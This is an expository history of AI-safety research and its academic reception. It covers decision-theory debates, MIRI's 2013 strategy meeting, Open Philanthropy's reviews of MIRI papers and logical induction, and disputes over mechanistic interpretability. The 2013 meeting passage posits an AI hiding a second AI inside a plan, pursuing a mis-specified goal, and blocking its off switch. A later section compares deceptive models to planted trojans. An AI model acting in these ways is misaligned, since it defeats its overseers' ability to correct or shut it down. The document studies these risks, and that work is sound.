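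In 2019 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. In his best-known example, a person must choose between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they choose it. The right box is empty, and choosing it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the person to choose the right box, and she would have left it out if she had expected them to choose the left. The person can see the bomb. They are also the last human alive, so their choice cannot affect their reputation.

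Causal and evidential decision theory tell her to pay the $100. Functional decision theory tells her to go left and take the bomb. Judged before the prediction, always going left is better than always paying $100, unless her death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Going left kills her in only one case in a trillion trillion and otherwise costs nothing. MacAskill thought taking the bomb was absurd, and proposed that when people know exactly what each option will bring, they should take the one with the best result.

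Abram Demski defended the theory at length in the comments. He compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. He argued that if a problem's description includes the odds of ending up in it, those odds should count when people judge a rule for dealing with it. Another commenter thought MacAskill's intuition was right for human beings. A person who sees the bomb might be only a simulation run by the predictor, but if she cares only about herself, she should still go right in case she is real. Updateless theory has no way to represent that kind of selfishness, though AI designers may not want their systems to have it.

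MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about whether two things compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. It may be calculating the negative of the ordinary answer, or the minus sign may mean "positive" in that country. If nobody can settle this for a calculator, it is hard to say when a predictor shares someone's decision procedure. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem but doubted that other theories could avoid it, because a causal decision theorist that is a computer program may also have to reason about what its own code could have done.

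### The remaining disagreement

Much of the dispute is about what a decision theory is for. Schwarz and MacAskill wanted to know which act is rational for a person already in a situation. Yudkowsky and Soares cared more about which kind of agent does well overall, and they expected AI systems to face such problems often because programs are easy to copy and predict. An engineer chooses a program's rule before the program faces any bomb, so the odds that Demski wanted to count are relevant to her. But she does not need a new theory of rationality to take them into account. MacAskill pointed out that she can use causal decision theory to ask which program will cause the best results, and still hold that some of the program's later acts are irrational. He also credited LessWrong's writers with paying more attention than academics to what kind of agent to be.

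The theory did reach a leading philosophy journal in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, a professional philosopher. The title comes from an older puzzle in which Death predicts where a man will be tomorrow and waits for him there. If the man follows causal decision theory, he cannot settle on a plan. Once he decides to stay in Damascus, he expects Death there and wants to flee to Aleppo, and once he decides to flee, he wants to stay.

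Yudkowsky and Soares had used a version of the puzzle in their 2017 paper. Suppose someone offers the man a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide, Death can't predict his choice, and he has an even chance of survival. If he follows causal decision theory, he turns the coin down. The theory treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so it values his options as if he already had an even chance without the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares credited the philosopher Arif Ahmed with a similar objection. Schwarz replied that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory goes wrong in such cases.

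Academics accepted proof-based cooperation much more readily than functional decision theory, most likely because a logician can check the FairBot proof without sharing MIRI's views about AI or rationality. Functional decision theory depends on a notion of impossible hypotheticals that nobody has defined, and on intuitions that its critics do not share. LessWrong's members were still debating the theory in July 2026, when one of them posted *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which proposed a name that Gauthier and McClennen would have recognised more easily.

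## Outside judgments of MIRI's research, 2013 to 2017

Donors had to decide whether MIRI's whole research programme was worth funding, whereas journal referees judged only individual papers. Between 2013 and 2017, one group of funders and their advisers left an unusually full record of how they decided.

### The October 2013 meeting

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky was co-head of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and later ran Open Philanthropy. Amodei was then a biophysicist at Stanford and now heads the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited and paraphrased 62-page transcript, so the wording is not always the speakers' own.

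They disagreed first about when to think about safety. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of handing a list of results to some AI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world. He thought its engineers would have to design for safety from the beginning. They would then know which parts they could build however they liked. If they started with a finished system, they might be able to reuse some parts, but probably could not fit a safe design around the whole.

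Steinhardt saw this as a matter of degree. The more technical work safety researchers did, he said, the longer engineers could wait to add the results. Building safety in from the start would take the least technical work but the most persuasion. Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely hard and concluded that researchers should wait for better tools. He imagined an AI that worked like a mapping service, suggesting a plan and leaving people to decide whether to follow it.

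Yudkowsky answered that such an AI might design a protein factory to cure malaria and include a second, smaller AI in the plans, labelled as related to efficiency. It would not need to hide anything, because the explanation would be too long for people to follow. Amodei replied that engineers could ask what would happen with and without that component, and the two forecasts would differ. Yudkowsky said this would work unless someone had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead, perhaps as a safety measure. He expected every simple precaution to leave a similar gap.

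Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 independent draws from a barrel all succeed, the next one very probably will too. But he did not think that testing an AI before it became far more capable and observing it afterwards could count as draws from the same barrel. Suppose an AI makes people smile, and for 10,000 trials it can do so only by making them happy. Once it can manufacture tiny smiling faces, it no longer needs people to produce smiles.

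Steinhardt and Amodei thought a system that brittle would break down long before it became powerful, because the world constantly changes. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and only its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. Failed predictions would let the AI correct a false belief, but a wrong goal would produce no failed predictions, so nothing would push the AI to correct it.

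This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not show that proofs would do better, because a proof also depends on someone stating the right goal. Yudkowsky claimed less for proofs than his critics supposed. He said formal logic was a poor fit for the outside world, and he wanted theorems only about how the machine reasoned and rewrote itself. Muehlhauser added that engineers should combine proofs, testing and spare hardware, as they do when they send a robot to Mars.

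### Learned components and the right recruits

Amodei asked whether MIRI could use a vision system that Google had trained by statistical methods. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put one inside a safe AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system supplied only beliefs about the world. He would be much more nervous about a mass of evolved programs that nobody understood, or about any learned component that decided how the AI would modify itself.

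But Yudkowsky was out of touch with machine learning. He suggested that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt corrected him: "neural networks are the hottest thing around." A year earlier, a neural network had won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Yudkowsky considered the newer deep networks different from the older ones, partly because researchers could look at what their inner layers represented, but Steinhardt called them a new brand of neural network.

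Steinhardt, then a graduate student, also described programs that watch an expert drive a car and infer what the driver is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky said he had not heard of this approach, known as inverse reinforcement learning, although computer scientists had been publishing on it for more than a decade. He guessed correctly that existing programs chose only among goals of a kind that people had described in advance. Even so, the approach was relevant to his own question of how a machine could learn human values.

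Muehlhauser wanted the most intelligent people he could find, and thought technical problems attracted them better than discussions of strategy did. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a hand-picked team, and that it needed an academic field on the scale of string theory. He urged MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers.

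Yudkowsky complained that outsiders proposed safe designs without trying to break them, a step that is routine in computer security. Karnofsky thought the outsiders simply had not taken the subject seriously yet. Steinhardt added that nobody should judge newcomers by the proposals they make in their first 100 hours. Muehlhauser was puzzled by the dispute because he spent much of his working day trying to interest academics. He thought the real differences were about which academics to approach and how much to do in public, since research on safe AI might also help someone build unsafe AI.

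The Löbian obstacle became MIRI's best-known technical problem partly because it suited the mathematicians MIRI recruited. Yudkowsky said he did not consider it a big obstacle to building AI, and that it might never arise in future designs. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", so other people could start work on it. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and still misunderstood it. He was much more excited about how a machine could learn what to value, but Yudkowsky had no equally precise version of that problem to offer.

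But outsiders could be too quick to see a familiar problem. Yudkowsky proposed designing an agent that has no incentive to remove its own off switch. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly checks an input and stops when it reads a 1, and was sure that specialists in program verification had solved something very similar. Yudkowsky objected that those specialists had dealt with fixed programs. An agent that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks has a reason to block the hand that reaches for its off switch, because being switched off means a lower stack. Steinhardt then agreed that there was a harder problem, though he would have worked on others first.

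### The design of the 2016 review

Three years later Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Karnofsky was one of the decision-makers. The four technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah, and Paul Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI, so the advisers already had differing views of the institute.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. At the foundation's request, it favoured work by newer staff, which would show what further hiring might achieve. The foundation also wanted to limit conflicts of interest over Christiano's earlier collaborations. Two advisers read each of the four written papers, and the foundation commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, MIRI's director, estimated how likely the outside reviewers were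 to call each paper good.

| Result | Subject | Soares's forecast of "good" | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem-proving paper | A logic that can trust its own proofs | 10% | Impressive |
| Vadim Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | Estimating answers that take too long to calculate | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect the logical links between statements | 20% | Sound but unexciting |
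| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning from results that arrive late | 8% | Weak |
| Logical induction | A combination of the two previous subjects | None | No outside review, because MIRI had not yet written it up |

The outside reviewers judged whether each result was new and sound, how much it added to the theory of reasoning with limited deductive power, and how hard it would be to match. For difficulty, the questionnaire offered two reference points, a graduate student working for a month and a handful of specialists working for six months. The advisers judged whether the problem was a real obstacle to safe AI. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and everyone then met for a day to compare impressions.

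### How good the mathematics was

Open Philanthropy summed up the work, apart from the theorem-proving paper, as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They stressed the lack of a supervisor because they thought a supervised student would get much more done.

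Open Philanthropy published the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer of the theorem-proving paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer thought the paper built on the right earlier work and was exceptionally well written, but wanted to see the method applied to an actual self-updating program.

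The paper on delayed results fared worst. It concerns a program that predicts the outcomes of longer and longer calculations, so each result takes longer to arrive. Suppose the program makes 10 predictions, then 1,000, then 100,000. A single toss of a fair coin decides every outcome in a batch, and the program receives the outcomes only when the batch ends. The best forecast is always 50 percent, but a standard method gives the most weight to whichever forecaster has the best record. If the third toss lands heads, it will give nearly all the weight to a forecaster who always says heads, because it treats that one toss as 100,000 pieces of evidence. MIRI's algorithm compares forecasters only on predictions spaced so widely that each result arrived before the next prediction, so it counts the three tosses as three pieces of evidence.

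One reviewer listed nine papers and theses on learning from delayed results, some of which MIRI had missed, and said MIRI had wrongly described another as requiring a limit on the delays. The reviewer thought the existing framework would have worked well and that MIRI had replaced it with unclear notation. The reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they looked repairable. A second reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

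Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted the missing steps. He also conceded that the notation was more unusual than necessary, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". But he rejected the suggestion that a simple standard method would do, since the paper included an example, much like the coin tosses, in which that method fails. He had correctly forecast the general lack of enthusiasm, but he had underrated the theorem-proving paper and had not expected anyone to find serious technical flaws.

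Isolation plausibly hurt this side of the work. Ramana Kumar worked in theorem proving, and the paper he co-wrote cited the right literature and impressed its reviewer. When MIRI's staff worked on online learning without a specialist, they missed papers, invented notation and left gaps that a colleague in the field might have caught. But two papers on different subjects are a small sample, and specialists miss things too. The second reviewer of the paper on delays could name only one other researcher who had worked on delays of any kind, and believed MIRI's setup was new.

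### Whether it was the right problem

The advisers were more critical of the agenda's relevance. They strongly agreed that MIRI's work would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They expected such AI to reason by rough rules learned from data, and doubted that paradoxes about proof would cause it many problems.

One adviser noted that the guarantee in "Inductive Coherence" covers only what a system will believe eventually, given unlimited time to think. A real machine has to act after a limited time, when it could be certain of something false and still satisfy the guarantee. The adviser preferred research like a recent correction to Q-learning, a common way of training machines by reward. The correction fixes the original method's systematic overestimates of how good the available choices are.

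Soares did not expect practical AI to be based on logic either, since MIRI used logic only as a model. But he argued that rough rules approximate some ideal, and if the ideal doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work well. He was content to leave improvements such as the one to Q-learning to machine learning researchers, who would make them anyway. He thought the real disagreements were about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first.

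Isolation explains less of this dispute, because Christiano and Dewey both knew MIRI's thinking well and long conversations with them did not resolve it. MIRI recognized machine learning as the likely route to general AI, but chose a different route because it doubted that anyone could make such a system safe. Its staff's lack of practical experience may still have affected their sense of how fast machine learning was advancing and what researchers could do to make it safer. MIRI had announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016, but had done too little on it for the reviewers to judge.

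Only halfway through the advisers' 20-year period, deep learning already underlies all the leading AI systems, which supports their view. MIRI's research did not change which kind of AI came first. This weakens the case for using idealised provers to study how such systems reason, but it does not refute Soares's argument that people need to understand that reasoning.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It was not confident in its own assessment, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment and the time its staff had spent on the review. One of its reservations was that how MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive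 of the problem.

### The paper left out

Soares had also proposed *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which MIRI had prepared for academic readers, but it did not go to the reviewers. He estimated at least a 40 percent chance that outside reviewers would call it good, well above his forecast for any paper the reviewers did read.

The problem comes from game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players who meet repeatedly and learn from each other's past moves will approach an equilibrium, provided each starts by giving the other's actual strategy some probability. That probability is the grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet for players who give some probability to every computable strategy. The ideal way to learn about all those strategies is not itself computable, so neither player's list includes the strategy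 the other is using.

Leike and his co-authors let the strategies consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could ask the oracle what the program will do and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random, with even odds, which makes the program's behaviour random too. With such an oracle, the list of possible strategies includes the ideal learners themselves, so each player can give the other's strategy some probability. No program can reproduce the oracle exactly, but a program with unlimited time can approach its answers.

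The paper extends a result by game theorists, using a tool that MIRI's researchers had developed with Christiano. His role in developing the tool may explain why the foundation left the paper out of its review. The paper's acceptance at a major conference suggests that the review underestimated how well academics could receive MIRI's mathematics, at least when Leike helped.

### Logical induction: a market in unproved statements

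One of the outside reviewers explained what MIRI was trying to do by using the example of whether the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7. Nobody knows the answer. Arithmetic determines it, so in standard probability theory the statement has a probability of 0 or 1, but someone who can't do the calculation should presumably say about 10 percent. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor published a general method for assigning such probabilities, which they called logical induction.

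Logical induction can be described with an imaginary market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Each day a slow but reliable theorem prover settles more statements. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

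Suppose the market trades a share each day in the statement that some distant digit of π is a 7, and the price stays at 15 cents. About one share in ten pays out a dollar, so a program that sells them gains 5 cents a share on average. If it waits for old bets to settle before making many new ones, it can limit its losses while its gains keep growing. In an unexploitable market, the price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

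Traders also keep prices logically consistent. If shares in a statement and in its opposite both cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and pay out only $1. "Inductive Coherence" had dealt with such logical links, while the paper on delays had dealt with patterns such as the frequency of 7s. Soares explains that the simplest methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, which is why the pair of papers interested MIRI. The market handles both tasks because traders can profit from either kind of mistake.

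The five researchers proved that a program can calculate such prices. Each day it takes a longer list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

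The market's prices also come to match its own predictions of later prices, since a trader could profit from any predictable difference between the two. This is a limited form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems, although it concerns beliefs and not the actions of a successor. The method is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, and nobody can tell how good the prices are when a machine has to act, so the adviser's objection to "Inductive Coherence" applies here as well.

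Logical induction is probably MIRI's most substantial extension of earlier academic work. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose. Garrabrant and his colleagues weakened the requirement to avoid such bets by considering only those that a fast program could find. Haim Gaifman had studied probabilities for sentences of logic in 1964, and three years later Ian Hacking asked what probability theory should demand of people who cannot see every consequence of their beliefs. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, also from the 1960s, combined the predictions of all possible programs.

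### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to provide about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the size of the first grant but less than the annual sum the foundation had rejected in 2016.

The foundation had changed its mind largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. The foundation had not previously found anyone with both qualities who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

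One favourable opinion is weak evidence for such an increase, and the foundation said it would not normally make a comparable grant on that basis alone. It now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's unusual approach had some chance of being extremely valuable, but the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

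## Interpretability: two communities studying the same models

Christopher Olah, one of the machine learning researchers who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016, later coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for another branch of safety research, which tries to work out the algorithms that a trained neural network carries out. Unlike MIRI, researchers in this branch studied the kind of system behind most of the recent progress in AI. But when they turned to language models in 2021, academics had already been examining the insides of such models for about five years. Their dealings with academics are better documented than MIRI's because both sides argued about them in public.

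### How the two communities formed

From about 2016, language researchers published analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar and meaning, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024). One of the main tools was the probe, a small program trained to detect a fact about a sentence from a network's internal numbers. To test whether a network encodes that a noun is plural, a researcher records its internal numbers for many sentences, trains a probe on some of these records, and checks whether the probe can identify plural nouns from the rest.

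By 2019 language researchers knew that a probe's good score could mean very little. Some probes had seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and a network may also contain a fact that it never uses. Researchers responded by adding control tasks, keeping probes simple, and changing the network's internal numbers to see whether its output changed. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020.

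Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers about networks that classify images. Most interpretability research on images at the time produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision, and researchers increasingly doubted that these maps were reliable. Olah wanted to distinguish this research from his own, which took an approach that was new in computer vision. He studied circuits, small groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable step. In 2021 members of the group, by then at Anthropic, began to study language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the group's goals and methods there directly continued what academics were already doing.

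Many of the people who followed them came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have assumed that those researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

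In 2023 the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing".

Whether research was labeled mechanistic sometimes depended more on who had done it than on the methods they used. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as a mechanistic technique. He credited it to a paper from David Bau's academic group on editing a model's factual knowledge, but classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic. By 2025 he was calling it one of the earlier really good papers in mechanistic interpretability. Two other teams had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020.

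Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and sorted papers partly by their authors' networks and training, so some of the division comes from their method. But they credit the newcomers with real advances, including the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that work together to continue a pattern. Given A B A B A, one head looks for an earlier A and others look at what came after it, so the model predicts B. This discovery extended language researchers' earlier work on single heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

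### Three features in two dimensions

The most detailed criticism came from inside the safety community. In a series of forum posts in 2023, MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued that the community's interpretability researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. He had often heard them advise beginners to start a project instead of reading much of the literature.

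Casper had also co-written a survey of more than 300 papers and other works on the internals of neural networks. Only 4 of its 21 subsections drew substantially on the safety community, and only one was about circuits. The count depends on how he and his co-authors divided the subject, and it measures variety, not quality. Still, someone who read only the forums would have missed most of the methods in the survey.

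Casper's longest criticism concerned superposition. Researchers had found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a possible reason, which is that a network can store more features than it has neurons if few of those features are present at once.

Suppose a network with two neurons must record whether a text is in French, about football or about cooking. The two neurons' values can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet. The network represents each of the three features as an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between the arrows, and adds up the arrows for the features present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the total points along that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero.

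| Features present | What the two neurons hold | French, football, cooking as read back |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Football | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and football | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text contains only one of the three features, the network recovers it perfectly. Two features come back at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one text in ten, fewer than 3 percent of texts contain more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with few errors. If each appears in half of all texts, the network makes errors on half of them. A researcher who looked only at the neuron that holds the first number would find that it responds to all three features.

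Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether training alone would produce such arrangements. One network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

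### Whether superposition was new

Casper objected that machine learning researchers already had a word, "entanglement", for neurons that mix several features. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described it in 2012, and by 2022 the literature on undoing it was large enough for a survey. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016 when writing about words with several meanings and the lists of numbers that represent them. Simon Thorpe had discussed in 1989 how a group of neurons could represent more things than it had neurons. Casper thought that Olah's 2017 and 2020 articles barely engaged with this work, and that two groups were now studying the same problem under different names.

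Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and related it to disentanglement, to theories of how brains encode information, and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has parts. They used a theorem from compressed sensing to set an upper limit on how many features a network could pack in. They thought their contribution was a clear demonstration that superposition occurs in neural networks, and a theory of when it does. Casper acknowledged that they discussed related work much more thoroughly than the earlier articles had.

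Entanglement and superposition do not mean quite the same thing. Suppose a network with two neurons stored only two features, French and football, as directions at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons. Each neuron would respond to both features, so the neurons would be entangled. But there would be no superposition, because the network would not be storing more features than it has neurons, and it could read both back without error. Elhage and colleagues also point out that disentanglement research usually looks for a few important factors, such as the lighting or angle of a picture, whereas superposition matters when a model has a huge number of rare features.

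Casper's criticism is therefore fair when applied to the earlier articles, which used partly new terms for a problem that others had already named. The 2022 paper, however, extends earlier work and credits it. One forum reader made a similar point in reply to Casper, who had not pointed to an older paper with the same experiments and conclusions. The reader also thought two vocabularies can help, because each draws attention to a different aspect of the same thing.

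Casper answered that the difference in terms had confused him and held him back. He said that research on disentanglement had produced useful ways to train networks that are easier to understand from the start, and that the safety community had not. When Anthropic's researchers did propose such a method, in which neurons in the same layer compete to be active, Casper complained that they hardly mentioned earlier versions of the idea, one of which a well-known image network had used in 2012.

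### Probes, trojans and programs

Casper's complaint about probing concerned a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. They trained a probe to tell from a language model's internal numbers whether a statement was true. They gave it pairs of contradictory statements and looked for a signal that marked exactly one of each pair as true. They called the method "contrast-consistent search" and described it as unsupervised, meaning that the probe learned without being told which statements were true.

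Casper said the paper used the word "probe" but did not engage with the literature on probes, in which others had already tried training probes without labels. He would have called the method "contrastive probing" and described it as self-supervised, because someone has to construct the pairs. He described both points as nitpicks. They establish a case of renaming, but Casper did not make the close comparison with earlier probes needed to show that the method itself was a rediscovery.

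Casper also thought that finding and fixing a deceptive model was nearly the same technical task as finding a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. He accepted that many safety researchers already knew this. One reader called the comparison a big stretch. Methods for detecting trojans look for a sharp change in behaviour when some cue appears, and a deceptive model may never behave very differently from an honest one.

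Casper's most ambitious criticism was that mechanistic interpretability requires something much like program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs. To explain a network, a researcher has to guess its algorithm and then test the guess, and Casper thought guessing was much harder. Synthesis researchers have long known that their methods fail on large problems, and even translation between two ordinary programming languages is only partly automatic. The safety community had avoided this difficulty by studying networks that did simple tasks, such as addition, for which a person can write the program by hand. Other academics had found ways to turn some networks into decision trees or short programs automatically.

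Several readers agreed that these fields deserved more attention but denied that anyone had reinvented them. One pointed out that Olah and Nanda had compared their work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable code from a finished program. Nanda had also consulted a reverse engineering expert, the reader added. Casper replied that Olah and Nanda had drawn an analogy to the field without taking any methods from it. Another reader observed that almost any scientific theory, including the equations for the movement of the stars, could count as a program.

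The readers were right about the word. At most, safety researchers had missed a chance to borrow from synthesis research. They had not rediscovered or renamed its findings, because they had not reached any particular result that synthesis researchers had already published.

Casper also doubted that work on toy problems would lead to useful results. Readers replied that scientists have often used simple cases to develop theories that worked on real ones. He agreed, but said that after six years, circuits research should have begun to produce competitive engineering tools, and he saw no clear trend in that direction.

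### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Another reader suggested an example that Casper had not used. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues published a method on the Alignment Forum called causal scrubbing, which tests whether a proposed explanation of a network is right. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts at Stanford had been publishing on a similar method since 2020. Their method uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description of a system's causes is faithful to a more detailed one.

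Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and it answers 6. She can then test her belief in either of two ways:

- **Geiger's method.** She also runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activity of those neurons into the first run. If she is right, they now hold 9 where they held 3, so the answer should change to 9 + 3 = 12.
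- **Causal scrubbing.** She copies the activity from a random run in which the first two numbers also add up to 3, such as 0, 3 and 8. She also replaces everything that her explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other random runs. If she is right, the answer should still be 6.

Geiger's method checks that the output changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing checks that it stays the same when it should. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) showed in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that each approach accepts some explanations that another rejects. Garriga-Alonso had helped develop causal scrubbing, and the three thanked Geiger and Chan for discussions.

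One of the developers of causal scrubbing told Casper's readers that the team had known Geiger's work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. If so, causal scrubbing was not a rediscovery of Geiger's work. But someone who had read only the original post would reasonably have thought it was, and would not have learned of the related method from it.

Casper had a different concern about causal scrubbing. Researchers had explored finding explanations to test by removing the parts of a network that a task did not seem to need. But in 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had made networks with random connections perform well just by deleting unhelpful connections. A part that can do a task on its own may therefore not do that task in the full network.

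*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a journal paper, has since brought the two lines of work together. It describes causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and several other methods in one mathematical language, so that researchers can compare them. The team included Noah Goodman, who had earlier worked with Owain Evans on inferring people's preferences. Open Philanthropy supported the work with a grant.

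### Finite factored sets

Casper's post also started an argument about causality. A reader who worked on the subject said that the Alignment Forum's knowledge of it seemed not to have advanced since a Judea Pearl textbook from the 2000s. His example was finite factored sets, a theory by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI.

Pearl's methods start with a list of variables, such as whether people smoke and whether they have cancer, and help researchers work out which could cause which. Garrabrant wanted to know what to do when nobody supplies the list. His theory starts with a set of complete outcomes and looks for ways to split it into factors, roughly as 12 splits into 3 × 4. For example, two coin tosses have four possible outcomes. The two results together identify the outcome, but so do the first result and whether the two match.

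Suppose the coins are independent and each lands heads 70 percent of the time. The first result does not change the odds for the second, but it does change the chance of a match, which is 70 percent after heads and 30 percent after tails. The data therefore fit a description in which the two coins are the basic factors and the match depends on both.

One reader argued that many academics were already working on the question behind Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, under the name "causal representation learning", and linked to an introductory survey. Another reader could not find finite factored sets in the survey. The first explained that he meant academics were asking the same question, not that they already had Garrabrant's theory. He said he had never seen their work mentioned in posts about finite factored sets, and that people who don't know a field are unlikely to improve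 on it.

A defender replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had built on it explicitly, and that the survey described the problem without solving it. He wrote, "Many people have thought about it but there is only one Garrabrant", but agreed that alignment researchers in general were insular and often reinvented things.

Finite factored sets extend Pearl's work. The exchange does not settle whether they also repeat something from causal representation learning. Nobody named an earlier result with the same content, and the defender's confidence in one man's talent does not show that none exists.

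### How far the communities have merged

Language researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest some practical reasons, including student interest, free pizza, and millions of dollars in grants from charities close to the safety community. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) argues that academics in general have not adopted the word, but agrees that the clash led to a productive dialogue.

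Researchers from the two communities have written papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists Casper, Geiger, Bau and the language researcher Mor Geva as authors alongside staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Saphra as an author and Geva as a senior adviser, and describes scattered research communities as having "increasingly converged" under the mechanistic label.

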